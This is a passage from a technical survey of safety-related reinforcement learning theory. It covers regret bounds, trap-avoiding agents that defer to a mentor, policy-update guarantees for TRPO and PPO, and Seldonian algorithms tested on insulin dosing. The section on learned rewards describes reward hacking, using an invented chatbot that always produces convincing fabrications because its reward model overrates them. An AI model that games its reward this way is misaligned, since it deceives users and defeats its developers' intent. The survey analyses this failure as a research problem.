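4. Follow this policy until the number of times the learner has tried some state-action pair has doubled. Return to step 1.

An optimistic learner chooses the option with the highest plausible reward, so it either chooses well or gathers data that correct its overestimate. Suppose a delivery robot knows one corridor well and estimates its reward at 0.6, give or take 0.05. It has tried another corridor only four times and estimates its reward at 0.4, give or take 0.5. The robot takes the second corridor because its reward could be as high as 0.9, while the first corridor's could be at most 0.65. If the second corridor really is worth 0.9, the robot loses nothing. If it is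 worth only 0.4, more trips shrink the margin. Once the margin is 0.2, the second corridor could be worth at most 0.6, and the robot goes back to the first.

The cost of a mistake depends on how long it takes to get back to a good state. Jaksch and colleagues measure this with the *diameter* $D$. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average. $D$ is the average travel time for the worst pair. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps satisfies

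$$T\rho^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\;\le\;34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\,\ln(T/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\rho^*$ is the average reward per step of the best policy. The square root of $T$ comes from the margins of error. After $n$ tries, a margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and the sum of these margins over all the tries grows only as $\sqrt n$.

### Five billion steps before the bound excludes anything

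Take a small environment with $D=10$, $S=20$, $A=4$ and $\delta=0.05$. After a million steps, the theorem limits regret to 56 million, although regret can't exceed one million. The bound is vacuous as long as

$$34\cdot10\cdot20\sqrt{4\,T\ln(20T)}\;\ge\;T$$

which is the case until $T$ reaches about 4.7 billion. A robot that makes one decision per second would need 148 years to get there. To guarantee an average regret of 0.1 per step takes about 560 billion steps.

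Jaksch and colleagues also proved a bound that grows only with the logarithm of $T$, but it depends on the gap between the best policy and the next best. If the gap is 0.1, the main term of this bound is vacuous for even longer, until about 45 billion steps. For an environment that changes a known number of times, they restart the algorithm at intervals. With a single change, the resulting bound is vacuous for about 9 quadrillion steps.

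UCRL2 may still perform well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The same paper also proves a lower bound, which is that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some environment, provided that there are at least ten states and ten actions and the diameter isn't too small. With $D=30$, $S=20$ and $A=10$, this is about 1,160 after a million steps, whereas the upper bound for UCRL2 is 265 million. UCRL2's worst-case regret could be anywhere between the two.

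Later work has narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) uses narrower margins where outcomes vary little. This reduces the bound to order $\sqrt{D\,\Gamma SAT}$, ignoring logarithms, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) gives $\sqrt{DSAT}$ for a related algorithm, UCRL-V, which would match the lower bound up to logarithms.

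These formulas leave out constants. If the factor of 34 and the logarithm stayed the same, the bound of Fruit and colleagues with $\Gamma=5$ would start to rule out some outcomes after about 100 million steps, and the bound for UCRL-V after about 18 million. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the initial phase of heavy exploration is about ten times shorter for its algorithm, UCRL3, than for UCRL2.

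### Two doors

A better analysis can't help if the diameter is infinite. Suppose a learner must choose between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a reward of 0. The learner can't come back, and nothing it observes beforehand indicates which door is which.

Let $p$ be the probability that the learner takes the left door. If the left door is the good one, its expected regret after $T$ steps is $(1-p)T$. If the right door is the good one, it is $pT$. These add up to $T$, so in one of the two worlds the expected regret is at least $T/2$, however long the learner runs. Waiting outside earns nothing, so its regret is $T$ in both worlds. No algorithm can do better than $T/2$ in both worlds, because the learner can't find out which door is good before going through one.

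The diameter can also be infinite because some state is unreachable, which is less harmful than a trap. *TUCRL*, the algorithm in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), handles this case, and its regret grew roughly as $\sqrt T$ in an experiment. However, the paper proves that no efficient learner can achieve logarithmic regret in this case without prior knowledge. A state the learner has never reached may be unreachable, or each attempt to reach it may have a one-in-a-million chance of success. In the paper's example, the best average reward is 1/2 if the state is unreachable and 1 if it is reachable, so the learner can never safely stop trying.

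Most theorems assume either that the environment contains no traps, as for UCRL2, or that something returns the learner to the start at regular intervals. Such resets are realistic for a video game, but Kosoy (2019) objects in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that for a spacecraft or a surgical robot they require a simulator that reproduces every relevant detail of the real world. A shield can keep a learner out of traps, but its designers need a model that shows where the traps are.

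### Optimal in the end

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask only that the learner eventually behaves as well as possible from wherever it happens to be. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, studied this for every deterministic environment that a computer program could generate, including those in which the next reward depends on the whole history. Let $V^*$ be the highest achievable discounted reward from the learner's present position and $V^\pi$ what its own policy will earn from there. The learner is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if

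$$V^*-V^\pi\to0$$

in every environment of the class. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time approaches zero, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

By this standard, a learner that has taken the wrong door is optimal, because all its actions now earn 0 and no policy could do better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) likewise describes an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally". Lattimore and Hutter consider this an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps.

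Even so, they proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount function is computable. Suppose a learner has two buttons, "up", which gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. A strongly optimal learner must eventually stop pressing "down" three times in a row, because each such run would noticeably lower its value. A second environment is identical up to that point, but from then on three consecutive presses of "down" make that button give a reward of 1, starting with the third press. The learner never discovers this because it no longer presses "down" three times in a row. On a scale where a constant reward of 1 has value 1, it gets 0.5, while always pressing "down" would get 0.81.

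Weak optimality is possible with an ordinary discount factor, but no computable policy of the kind studied can achieve it, because an environment can run the learner's program, predict its next action and reward only the other action.

These results concern deterministic policies. Random exploration makes it impossible to predict which runs of actions a learner will never try. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, analysed an agent that repeatedly draws an environment at random from those it considers possible, in proportion to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. They proved that the expected difference between $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ approaches zero, even if the environments involve chance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent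 in General Environments*, proved strong asymptotic optimality for an agent that looks only a limited distance ahead and explores more when it expects to learn more.

Neither result limits how long this takes, and neither prevents the learner from entering a trap first. To show that regret grows more slowly than $T$, Leike and colleagues had to assume that the environment is recoverable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that without this assumption, regret can grow in proportion to $T$ even for an agent that knows the environment perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards is worth 1, while 0.05 at every step forever is worth only 0.5. The agent therefore takes the 1 and forgoes 0.05 at every later step.

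### An advisor who avoids traps

Since the learner can't safely find out which door is good, it has to get that information from elsewhere. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the learner can hand over any decision to an advisor and see what the advisor does and what happens. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose the best action with at least some small probability $\varepsilon$. It doesn't have to be good at the task, and if all actions are safe, even an advisor who picks at random qualifies.

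The learner begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it.
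3. Otherwise it delegates the decision.
4. It updates its beliefs and removes any hypothesis that has become too improbable. After a fixed number of steps, it draws again.

In the two-door example, the advisor would avoid a different door under each hypothesis. The learner therefore delegates to the advisor, whose choice shows which hypothesis is correct.

Kosoy uses a discount factor $\gamma$, which gives the learner a planning horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Total regret grows as the 3/4 power of the horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. If the constants were 1, a learner with a horizon of 100 million steps would have a total regret of about a million, or 0.01 per step, and would delegate about 100 times.

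The regret bound has large constants, including a factor of $N^{3/2}$ for $N$ hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a value of 10 for the parameter that measures how harmful ordinary mistakes are, the bound is vacuous until the horizon reaches about 350 million steps, even if Kosoy's unspecified constant is 1. The theorem also requires the true environment to be one of the hypotheses, and it covers only finite sets of states and actions.

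### Pessimism instead of optimism

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) reverses UCRL2's optimism. Its agent also considers a set of plausible environments, but it chooses the policy with the best worst case across that set. The agent builds the set by adding environments in order of decreasing probability until their total probability exceeds a level $\beta$.

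Suppose the agent considers both arrangements of the two doors equally likely. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the set contains both, so the worst case behind either door is 0. The agent defers to a human mentor whenever every option has a worst case of 0, so it defers here. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the set needs only one arrangement, and the agent might walk through the door that is good in that arrangement. The agent also defers at random, and is more likely to do so when the mentor seems able to earn more than the pessimistic policy.

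Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They also proved that, for any event in a class the designers fix in advance, a high enough $\beta$ makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it. If nobody has ever drained a certain reservoir, for example, the agent probably won't either, even if the designers never thought of that possibility.

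The result also applies to good events, so it discourages harmless innovations. If the mentor causes an event once, even by accident, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it.

The true environment and the mentor's policy must be among the possibilities the agent considers. The agent can consider infinitely many, so this assumption is much weaker than Kosoy's, which requires a finite list. But Cohen and Hutter don't give a rate, and they acknowledge that the necessary calculations may be intractable.

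### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no probabilities over environments. At each step, its learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what action they would take. The goal is to survive the whole run, so the paper multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A risk of one in 10,000 per step leaves a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

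They first proved that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, any learner that asks the mentor about a vanishing fraction of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, suppose situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 30,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 60,000. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. Over a million steps, a learner that asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It guesses wrong about half the time, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 2%.

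Two assumptions make the problem solvable. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples in ordinary online learning. The other is *local generalisation*. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))|\le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

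In words, what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do now.

The learner uses a version of Hedge to predict the mentor's action. If the mentor took that action in an earlier situation within a set distance of the current one, the learner takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to collect data for Hedge. Hedge limits the number of wrong predictions, and the distance check limits the harm from each. If $L=1$ and the distance is 0.001, 50 mistakes add at most 0.05 to the total risk. For longer runs the distance is smaller, and the added risk over the whole run approaches zero.

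A learner can survive without earning a high reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. It splits regret into two parts. The first measures how much worse the learner's actions are than the mentor's in the states the learner visits. The second measures how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. Behind the wrong door, the first part is zero because every action is equally bad, and the second is almost $T$. Asymptotic optimality leaves out the second part.

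They proved that a learner which reliably avoids catastrophe for every possible $\mu$ also keeps both parts small. With $n$ numbers to describe each state, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

For $n=1$, this is $T^{3/4}$. If the constants were 1, the learner would ask at 1% of steps over a run of 100 million. For $n=10$, the exponent is about 0.95, and reaching the same rate would take a run of $10^{44}$ steps. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to knowing reliably when a situation is unfamiliar.

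*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that has no mentor but can abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, and acting earns a reward that may be arbitrarily negative but changes gradually between similar situations. The learner can therefore infer from moderately bad results which situations to avoid, and its average regret approaches zero. This result assumes that abstaining is always harmless and that each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution, so the learner's actions can't lead it into a trap. Neither condition holds for a surgical robot, because stopping halfway through an operation can harm the patient and each situation depends on what the robot has already done.

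### Small errors in the reward, large regret

UCRL2 and the agents of Kosoy and of Cohen and Hutter all maximise the reward they are given. For many tasks nobody can write down the right reward, so developers learn it from data. To train a chatbot, for example, they ask people to compare answers, fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the chatbot to score highly on that model. If the learned reward is wrong, the chatbot may have almost no regret under it but a great deal under the true reward.

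In 2024, Fluri and colleagues showed that a learned reward with a small average error can still lead to a large regret. In an invented example, a chatbot has two possible answers to a question, a sound one with a true reward of 0.8 and a convincing fabrication with a true reward of 0. In the training data, 99.9% of the answers are sound. The learned reward is correct for the sound answer but is 1 for the fabrication, so its average error on this data is only 0.001. A policy that maximises the learned reward always fabricates, and its regret is 0.8.

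The average error is low because fabrications are rare in the data, but the trained chatbot produces only fabrications. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same mechanism in general terms. Optimisation moves the policy towards answers whose reward the reward model overestimates, so accuracy on the original data doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

If every answer makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data and the average error is $e$, then the error on any one answer, and therefore the regret, is at most $e/p$. In the example this bound is $0.001/0.001=1$, which rules nothing out. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. A real chatbot can produce so many different answers that $p$ is practically zero and the bound is useless.

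### Conditions under which a bound returns

Developers usually don't maximise the learned reward outright. They add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta\hat R}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. $\hat R$ is the learned reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. For this kind of training, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that

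$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,C\,\operatorname{Var}(R-\hat R)$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, and regret includes the penalty. The variance is over the answers whose reward the developers checked. An error that is the same for every answer doesn't matter, because it doesn't change which answers the chatbot prefers. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which any answer is more common than in the data, either under the trained policy or under any policy trained on a mixture of the learned and true rewards.

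In the example, the variance is about 0.001 throughout, and everything depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Fabrications | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.801 | 0.794 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.810 | 0.759 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 29% | 0.858 | 0.570 | 4 |
| 50 | 96% | 0.991 | 0.035 | 24 |

The theorem gives a useful guarantee when the penalty is strong. If the penalty is weak, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward collapses, and the bound no longer rules anything out.

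Better data also help. If half of the checked answers were fabrications, $C$ couldn't exceed 2. A reward model with an error variance of 0.0001 on those data would then have a regret of at most 0.005, even with $\beta=50$. But it's difficult to know which answers to check, because that depends on what the chatbot will produce after training.

The same trade-off appears without any training. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes $n$ answers and a program picks the one with the highest learned reward. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that, by the learned reward, the selected answer beats an ordinary one in a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons, or 99% for $n=99$. But the regret by the true reward can grow as $\sqrt n$ times the reward model's typical error. The paper's method, PrivBoN, makes the choice partly random, which also protects the privacy of the people whose data trained the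 reward model. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_r$ and the amount of randomness is $\sigma$, the average overestimate levels off at $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$ as $n$ grows. With $\sigma_r=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.2$, that limit is 0.05, but the selected answer beats an ordinary one only 64% of the time.

Developers can also correct the reward as they go, instead of restraining the optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) runs pairs of policies, collects feedback on them and updates the reward. The main factor in its regret bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{Td}$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a policy's behaviour. Because the feedback concerns what the current policies do, a policy that exploits an error in the reward also produces the data that reveal the error. But someone has to run that policy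 first, which is acceptable for a chatbot in a test environment but not when the exploit is an irreversible mistake.

The theorem of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues avoids the problem of wrong rewards. Their learner never sees a reward and relies only on the mentor's actions, so the bound holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that nobody has been able to specify. However, the bound only compares the learner with the mentor. If the mentor drives badly by the true reward, the learner may drive almost as badly and still satisfy the theorem.

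## Guaranteed improvement from one policy update to the next

Monotone improvement requires that no update lower the expected return $J$, whereas regret bounds and convergence proofs allow a single update to make a learner much worse. Researchers have tried to guarantee monotone improvement by limiting how far each update changes the policy, or by testing a new policy statistically before relying on it.

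### Why an estimated gain can be wrong

In an invented example, a delivery robot earns 0.5 by taking the corridor. It could instead take the lift and choose between two exits upstairs. The front exit earns 0.6 and the back exit earns 0. The robot currently always takes the corridor, but it would use the front exit if it went upstairs.

The *advantage* $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the extra reward from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. Taking the lift has an advantage of 0.1, and the back exit has an advantage of −0.6. Suppose an update changes each decision with probability $\alpha$, so the robot sometimes takes the lift and, once upstairs, sometimes takes the back exit. Its expected reward is then

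$$0.5+0.1\,\alpha-0.6\,\alpha^2$$

The robot collected its data under the old policy and never went upstairs, so an estimate based on that data includes only the gain of $0.1\alpha$. The loss is proportional to $\alpha^2$ because it requires both changes in the same run. A small update therefore helps, but any $\alpha$ above 1/6 makes the robot worse. Neural networks are prone to this problem because one update affects many states.

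Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for the gain from switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tA_\pi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The gain is the sum of the old policy's advantages along a run of the new policy. If the robot takes the lift and the back exit, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.6. They add up to −0.5, which is the difference between earning 0 and earning 0.5. The formula requires the states that the new policy will visit, which nobody knows before running that policy. Practical methods use the states the old policy visited instead.

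### The penalty for changing the policy

Kakade and Langford limited the resulting error for policies that mix a small share of a new policy into the old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any two policies that choose actions at random. To measure the change in one state, add up the absolute changes in the action probabilities and halve the total. Let $\alpha$ be the largest such change in any state, and $\varepsilon$ the largest advantage, ignoring its sign. The argument goes roughly as follows:

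1. Run the two policies side by side with the same random numbers. In each state, they can be made to choose the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
2. After $t$ steps, they have made the same choices throughout with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^t$. If so, they are in the same state. The probability that they have separated is at most $t\alpha$.
3. In any one state, the new policy's average advantage is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon$. Using the old policy's states at step $t$ therefore causes an error of at most $4\alpha\varepsilon\cdot t\alpha$.
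4. Discount these errors and add them up. The sum of $t\gamma^t$ over all steps is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$.

If $L(\pi')$ is the return estimated from the old policy's states, then

$$J(\pi')\;\ge\;L(\pi')-\frac{4\,\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Keeping the old policy makes the right side equal to the present return. A learner that always picks the policy that maximizes the right side can therefore never get worse.

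With $\gamma=0.99$, the estimated gain is at most $200\,\alpha\varepsilon$ and the penalty is $39,600\,\alpha^2\varepsilon$. The penalty is larger whenever $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.005, so the theorem can't guarantee improvement from any update that changes an action's probability by more than half a percentage point. Going from choosing an action half the time to choosing it always would take at least 100 guaranteed updates. A later version of the theorem halves the penalty, which raises the limit on $\alpha$ only to about 0.01.

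The theorem also assumes that all the advantages are known exactly. Kakade and Langford's algorithm instead estimates from sample runs whether an update will help. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, there are four actions, and the algorithm stops once it can't guarantee finding a policy with an average advantage above 0.1. To ensure with 95% confidence that every update is an improvement, the algorithm needs about 1.4 million runs before each of up to 7,200 updates.

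Kakade and Langford's guarantee applies to the average return from a set of restart states that the designers choose. Spreading these states widely helps the learner discover rarely visited parts of the environment. However, the return from the real starting point may fall in the meantime, and Kakade and Langford point out that an update can't always improve both returns.

### What TRPO and PPO do instead

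Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty in the theorem would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and searches for the best update within a *trust region*, a set of policies close to the old one. It defines closeness using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The theorem would require a limit on this divergence in every state, but TRPO limits only the average over the states in its data.

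In one later experiment with a simulated humanoid, the best limit on the average divergence was 0.07. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's penalty for an update that reaches this limit is at least $2,700\,\varepsilon$, while the estimated gain is at most about $37\,\varepsilon$. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that limiting the average divergence does at least bound how much an update can lose, and reports that such updates usually improve the policy in practice.

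PPO, which Schulman and others introduced in 2017, is simpler and much more widely used. For each action in the data, it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

The clip function raises ratios below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers ratios above 1.2 to 1.2. If the policy chose a good action 10% of the time before the update, raising this probability above 12% does not increase PPO's objective any further.

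Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio past the limit but doesn't prevent it from going past. All the ratios are 1 at the start of an update, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping and may overshoot. Once a good action's ratio exceeds the limit, that action no longer contributes to the update, so nothing in the objective brings the ratio back down.

### Experiments with simulated robots

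Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, checked whether PPO and TRPO behave as the theory predicts. Each update uses about 2,000 state-action pairs to estimate the direction that most increases the return. These estimates were only weakly related to one made from ten million pairs, and sometimes unrelated or negatively related, yet the robots kept improving.

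They also found that, early in training, the estimated return that the algorithms maximise rose and fell roughly in line with the true return. Later, updates that increased the estimate often reduced the true return. With far more data, TRPO's updates matched the true return much better, but PPO's still pointed towards lower returns.

They also found that the network that estimates the value of each state was wrong by about 50% on a walking task. The algorithms calculate advantages from these estimates. Even small value errors can undermine a guarantee for learners that always switch to the action with the highest estimated value. Kakade and Langford note a bound that permits a loss of 1.98 from an error of 0.01 when the discount factor is 0.99 and values lie between 0 and 1. That loss is larger than the whole range of values. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) tries to restore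 steady improvement for learners that approximate values. Its guaranteed lower bound held throughout tests on classical control tasks, which are much simpler than training a humanoid.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that PPO's largest ratios regularly exceeded the clipping limit, although the average KL divergence stayed small. They also listed nine details of the standard PPO program that the original description of PPO barely mentions or omits, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained at least 80 agents for each of several combinations, and the table gives the agents' average rewards.

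| Algorithm | Extra details | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The extra details mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. With those details, PPO without clipping did about as well as PPO with clipping on the humanoid task and somewhat worse on the other two.

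Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, found no clear link between staying within the trust region and improving performance. On the hopping task, standard PPO exceeded its ratio limit and earned more reward than two variants that stayed within it. They attribute PPO's success mainly to the larger number of updates it gives the value network. An older algorithm with no trust region matched PPO on standard benchmarks once it updated its value network as thoroughly. They also note that TRPO normally takes the largest step its limit allows, whereas the theoretically recommended step is very small.

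### Training language models

Developers use descendants of PPO to train language models to reason. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The reward comes at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers usually don't discount rewards, so $\gamma=1$, which makes the original penalty infinite.

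Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for responses of up to $T$ tokens. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the penalty is

$$2\,T(T-1)\,\alpha^2$$

The estimated gain is at most $2T\alpha$, so the theorem can certify an update only if $\alpha$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For 4,096 tokens, this limit is about 0.00024, which is 20 times stricter than the one in the earlier example. Another theorem gives a bound that uses the average change instead of the largest. Its penalty is always at least twice the estimated gain, so it can bound the size of a loss but never certify an improvement.

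In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated that the classical penalty is 1,677 for responses of 4,096 tokens when the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 at every token, although the reward can't exceed 1. Their best new bound reduces the penalty to 4.1, but they also assume that the old and new probabilities of complete responses differ by at most 0.05, measured in the same way as $\alpha$. That assumption alone means the average reward can't change by more than 0.05, so the new bound is still vacuous at these numbers, although they describe their guarantee as non-vacuous.

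The policy that produced the data may also differ from the one the theorem assumes. Developers often generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two round numbers differently. In models that route each token to a few specialised subnetworks, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different subnetworks. One program may then give a token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore discard a whole response if the two distributions differ too much at any token. This stabilised training in their experiments, but it doesn't show that the theorem's assumption holds for responses that nobody sampled.

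PPO's ratio is also a poor measure of how much the policy changes when there are many possible tokens. Qi and colleagues give two examples. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100, so PPO clips the update, although it moves only 1% of the total probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19%, but PPO doesn't clip that update because the ratio is 0.81.

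One experiment tested the consequences on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve some of the time. Without a trust region, performance eventually collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. The collapse was caused by at most 0.5% of the updates, which punished wrong answers by lowering a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking these updates was enough to keep training stable. Limiting policy changes was therefore essential here, unlike in the robot experiments, but the theorem is far too weak to explain why a limit of 0.5 is enough.

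Their own method limits the change in probability directly, and it learned faster and more stably than the usual clipping. *TROLL* (2025) also calls clipping a crude approximation and enforces a KL limit at each token.

*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip each token separately, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld clip whole responses. *EPIC* avoids the error from using the old policy's states by weighting each token by the ratio for the entire text up to that point. If the advantages are exact, the estimated gain then equals the true gain. But these ratios can become enormous. If every token in a response becomes 1% more likely, the ratio after 4,096 tokens is about $5\times10^{17}$. A few responses could dominate any estimate, so the practical algorithm averages the ratios over the length of the text and clips them, and the exact guarantee no longer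 applies.

### Testing a new policy before using it

In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh proposed *high-confidence policy improvement*, which doesn't limit the size of the update:

1. Split the recorded data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a promising new policy, by any method.
3. Use the second part to compute a lower confidence bound on its return.
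4. Switch to the new policy only if this bound exceeds a level that the user has set, such as the old policy's return. Otherwise keep the old policy.

The user also sets the acceptable probability of error, $\delta$. The guarantee holds no matter how the candidate policy was chosen, because the policy is tested on data that were not used to choose it.

One way to get the bound is Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent trials give returns between 0 and 1 with average $\bar X$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true average is at least

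$$\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Certifying a gain of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 trials, because the subtracted margin is then 0.01. A policy whose true gain is exactly 0.01 would fail this test about half the time. With 60,000 trials, the margin is only 0.005, and that policy would pass at least 95% of the time. These figures assume that the old policy's return is known.

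Running the new policy for 15,000 trials may be dangerous, so Thomas and colleagues evaluate it on data from the old one. They multiply each return by the probability of that run's actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. This makes the average correct for the new policy, but individual values vary much more. Suppose the new policy chooses a certain action 90% of the time at each of ten steps, and the old one chose it 50% of the time. A run with that action at every step has its return multiplied by $1.8^{10}$, or about 357. Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 1.9 billion runs instead of 15,000.

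Tighter inequalities considerably reduce the number of trials needed, and approximate tests, such as Student's *t*-test, reduce it further. If the trial returns have a standard deviation of 0.1 and need no weighting, a *t*-test needs only about 270 trials for a margin of 0.01. However, the *t*-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which can be badly wrong if the new policy has rare but severe failures.

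### Seldonian algorithms and insulin doses

A higher return can hide a specific harm. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues generalised the method to *Seldonian algorithms*, which they named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function $g$ that is positive if a policy behaves in an unacceptable way. If $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns for data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

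$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta$$

The algorithm may also report that it has found no acceptable solution, so a shortage of data doesn't force it to guess.

One of their experiments concerned insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. A common formula for the dose at a meal is

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{carbohydrates}}{c_1}+\frac{\text{blood sugar}-\text{target}}{c_2}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are settings for the individual patient. For a meal with 60 g of carbohydrates, a blood sugar level 60 mg/dL above target, $c_1=10$ and $c_2=30$, the dose is 8 units. Changing $c_1$ to 8 raises it to 9.5 units, which may control high blood sugar better but may also push the level dangerously low.

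The Seldonian algorithm adjusted the two settings in a computer simulation of diabetes. The reward covered both high and low blood sugar, and a separate constraint required that the new settings not make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm without this constraint often proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm rarely did, and it still improved the treatment, but it needed more data before it changed the settings.

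With a single reward, the designers would have to guess how many hours of high blood sugar are as bad as one episode of low blood sugar. The constraint makes this unnecessary, but it only limits the average frequency of such episodes, and a patient could still have a severe one. The amount of data required is also a problem outside a simulator. If each trial is a day of treatment, 15,000 trials take 41 years, so a real application would have to use tighter tests, pool data from many patients or settle for detecting larger changes.

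### Repeated tests and changing environments

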